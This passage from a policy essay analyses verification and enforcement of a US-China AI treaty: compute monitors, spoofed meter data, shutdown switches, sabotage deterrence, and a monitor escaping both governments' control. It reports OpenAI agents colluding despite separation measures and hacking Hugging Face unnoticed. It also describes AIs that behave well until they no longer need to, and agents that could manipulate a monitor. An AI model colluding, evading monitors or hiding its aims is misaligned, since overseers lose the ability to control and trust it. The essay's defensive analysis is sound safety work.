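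The treaty could make a halt less useful to an attacker by requiring both states to admit extra inspectors within 24 hours of any halt. A government with an innocent reason for the halt would lose little by letting them in. If A refused, B would have much better evidence than the halt itself. B could then start its own national monitor and withdraw from the limits on training. This works only if B has kept a national monitor ready.

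### One state feeds it false data

State A might instead leave the monitor intact and feed it misleading data. A digital signature on a power meter's reading shows which meter sent the reading and that nobody has changed it since, but A could have connected the meter to the wrong cable. State B needs a source that A does not control, such as thermal satellite images or inspectors with their own instruments.

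The deception lasts until one of these sources contradicts it. If each centre has a 10% chance of an inspection every month, and inspectors always spot a false meter, A would have a 28% chance of deceiving the monitor about one centre for a year. For three centres, the chance falls to about 2%. Visits on a fixed schedule would work less well. Kokotajlo worries that a company could do forbidden work in the month between two audits. He prefers research logs that the public can read in real time, but A could falsify those too.

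Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, expresses doubt that any such checks could be highly reliable against a determined state, especially one that sets millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. It suggests that AI models everywhere should have safeguards against doing this work, but acknowledges that people who repair the monitoring need to study the same weaknesses.

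A's agents could also tamper with a meter in B to make a lawful training run look illegal. If the monitor can impose only a 72-hour suspension, B loses three days and can clear itself by inviting inspectors. But a single false reading could cause irreparable damage if the monitor can trigger the destruction of a data centre.

### There is no time to confer

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, with each advance speeding up the next. Under Plan A, the world would keep building computing power while limiting improvements in software. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An explosion that would originally have taken a year could then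 take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

These figures depend heavily on the estimate of five. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, an explosion would take about three months in 2033 and three weeks in 2040. Even then, governments would have little time to argue. In 1962, Canada's Cabinet needed two days just to approve a military alert.

The 72-hour suspension is the right safeguard here, because both states would have approved it in advance and the monitor could impose it within minutes. If the run could resume afterward unless both governments objected, A would only have to stall until the suspension expired. B should therefore be able to renew it once while an arbitrator considers the evidence. If A's engineers ignored the order, B could halt the monitor, which would stop declared training in both countries through the linked chips.

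Forethought raises a more drastic possibility for enforcing Plan A, in which very reliable AI systems would bomb data centres without human approval if they detected a violation. Their error rate would have to be extraordinarily low. If a system checked 50 centres every hour and wrongly reported a violation once in a million checks, it would bomb an innocent centre about once every two years and three months. Requiring several independent detections would reduce the errors, but only if A could not falsify them together. Such a system would also seem to contradict what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in November 2026 about keeping humans involved in military decisions. The shortage of time is a poor reason to automate an attack, though it is a good reason to automate a short suspension.

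### Would a rival's shutdown switch keep the peace?

Under Plan A, the United States and China could each disable or destroy the other's new chips. Kokotajlo thinks this would stabilise the agreement because either country would lose so much by doing so. If China destroyed American data centres, it would have to assume that the United States would destroy Chinese ones in return. Neither country would do this over a tariff, but either might do it to stop the other from gaining overwhelming power. Each government would therefore avoid AI projects that could frighten the other that much.

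Forethought replies that the comparison with nuclear deterrence actually suggests cheating would go unpunished. The United States does not attack Russia with nuclear weapons because Russia would retaliate. By the same logic, China would not destroy an American data centre that was breaking the agreement, because the United States would then destroy China's.

Punishment could leave the victim further behind. Under Plan A, China has roughly half as much computing power as the United States in 2040. If both sides destroyed the new data centres, the older chips in storage would survive, leaving China with only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and it would lose its own. Forethought doubts that a government would sacrifice most of its physical economy,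 particularly if it had to decide within days.

Kokotajlo accepts that governments might be "too chicken" to act if an American project would probably turn out fine, but says they would at least have had years to examine the evidence and would still act if they expected the United States to conquer them. The switch seems likely to deter a government from the most blatant breaches, but many breaches would be ambiguous. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while the warning of an AI breakout might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts.

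### A reason to strike first

A state that planned to break away would want to disable the switch on its own chips and keep the one on its rival's working. Forethought sketches a version of this plan, in which the cheater sabotages the monitoring, secretly starts an intelligence explosion and keeps copying the results to a safe place. The cheater also prepares to destroy the other side's data centres as soon as the other side finds out.

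If these preparations raised P to 0.9 in Aarne and Petrie's model, breaking the agreement would give the cheater 1.22 and its rival 0.14. A rival that suspected such a plan would have a strong reason to use its own switch while it still worked. Like nuclear weapons, a switch prevents a first strike only if the other side can't destroy it first.

How easily A could get around B's shutoff depends on its design. If A's chips stop when they receive a signal from B, A can protect them by jamming the signal or bombing the transmitter. If they need a regular code from B to keep running, as Kokotajlo suggests, attacking the transmitter would shut them down. A would have to tamper with the chips, which is slower and easier for inspectors to notice. But a fire at the transmitter would also stop the chips unless they stored a few days' worth of codes, and those codes would give A the same few days to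 act after B cut it off.

A switch that pauses chips for a week would be a more credible threat than one that destroys them, because a government could risk using it on uncertain evidence. It would also be easier to abuse in a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie discuss licences that would let each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing. They expect these licences to mainly affect bargaining, because a state that was falling behind could press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

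Fear of what a leading state might do later could lead to war even if that state meant no harm. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies a game in which State A is about to gain a decisive advantage and State B must choose whether to attack before it does. A tries to convince B that it would not use the advantage to threaten B's sovereignty. Promises are easy to make, so giving B a working switch might be more persuasive, provided B believed A had no secret way round it.

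### Deterrence by sabotage

States may be able to threaten each other's AI projects without any agreement. Large AI projects are vulnerable to cyberattacks and other sabotage, so a state that tried to build a dominant AI would have to expect its rivals to disrupt the attempt. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and suggest it may soon exist between major powers. They say they are not advocating attacks, and think careful management could discourage dangerous projects while preventing escalation.

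Sabotage has some advantages over a shared switch. Neither state has to install a rival's equipment in its chips or agree on what counts as a breach. The threat may also be more believable, because a state can disrupt one project without automatically losing its own data centres. But nobody can be sure in advance that an attack would work. A would have good reason to strengthen its defences, and B might discover only in a crisis that it could no longer get into A's systems. B would also have to keep its methods secret, which makes it hard to show A that the threat is real.

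*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that this kind of deterrence will be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. A state that could not sabotage its rival by these means might see few other ways to protect itself. Deterrence might also lead states to build AIs that strongly favour their own side and act against foreigners, which could make the AIs more dangerous to everyone. The paper acknowledges that the race also carries a risk of escalation, and that deterrence could give people more time to make AI safer.

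The threat of sabotage would be more useful to A and B as a backup to a joint monitor than as a substitute for one. B could respond to a confirmed breach with a pause, then inspections, then its own restrictions, instead of starting with an attack. The monitor would also give B better evidence of what A was doing. But if A's intelligence agencies regularly broke into B's data centres to prepare for sabotage, B might blame the agencies for every fault in the monitor.

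### The system escapes both owners

A and B could both lose control of the monitor if it did not follow their instructions or if a copy ran on machines they didn't know about. The split key and double signatures would not help much, because they are designed to stop one state from acting without the other. A copy with open weights could run without the key, and an intruder could bypass the signature check.

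*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's agents had worked together despite measures meant to keep them separate. The owner may not notice such a failure. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking another company, Hugging Face.

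The best safeguard is a power switch that either state can use by hand to shut the system down and that the monitor's software cannot reach. This works as long as the system is confined to known machines. If it has spread beyond them, the two governments would have to search for it together and show each other network records they normally keep secret. Each could still protect its own data centres by disconnecting them from the monitor.

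Mistrust could delay the response when time matters most. If the monitor cleared a suspicious training run in A, B would probably assume that A had redirected the monitor, and B couldn't tell whether A's denial was true. A might also resist a halt because the error benefited it. The treaty should therefore let B stop the system without accusing anyone, and each state should hold a sealed copy of the records for a joint investigation.

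Testing may not give much warning either. Kokotajlo points out that an advanced AI with the wrong goals might behave well until it no longer needed to. A narrow monitor is probably less dangerous than the general systems he has in mind, but it would watch data centres full of other AI agents, some more capable than itself. If those agents could send it messages, they might manipulate it or enlist its help. A and B should send it readings through one-way connections and let it issue only a few fixed commands, none of which could destroy a data centre.
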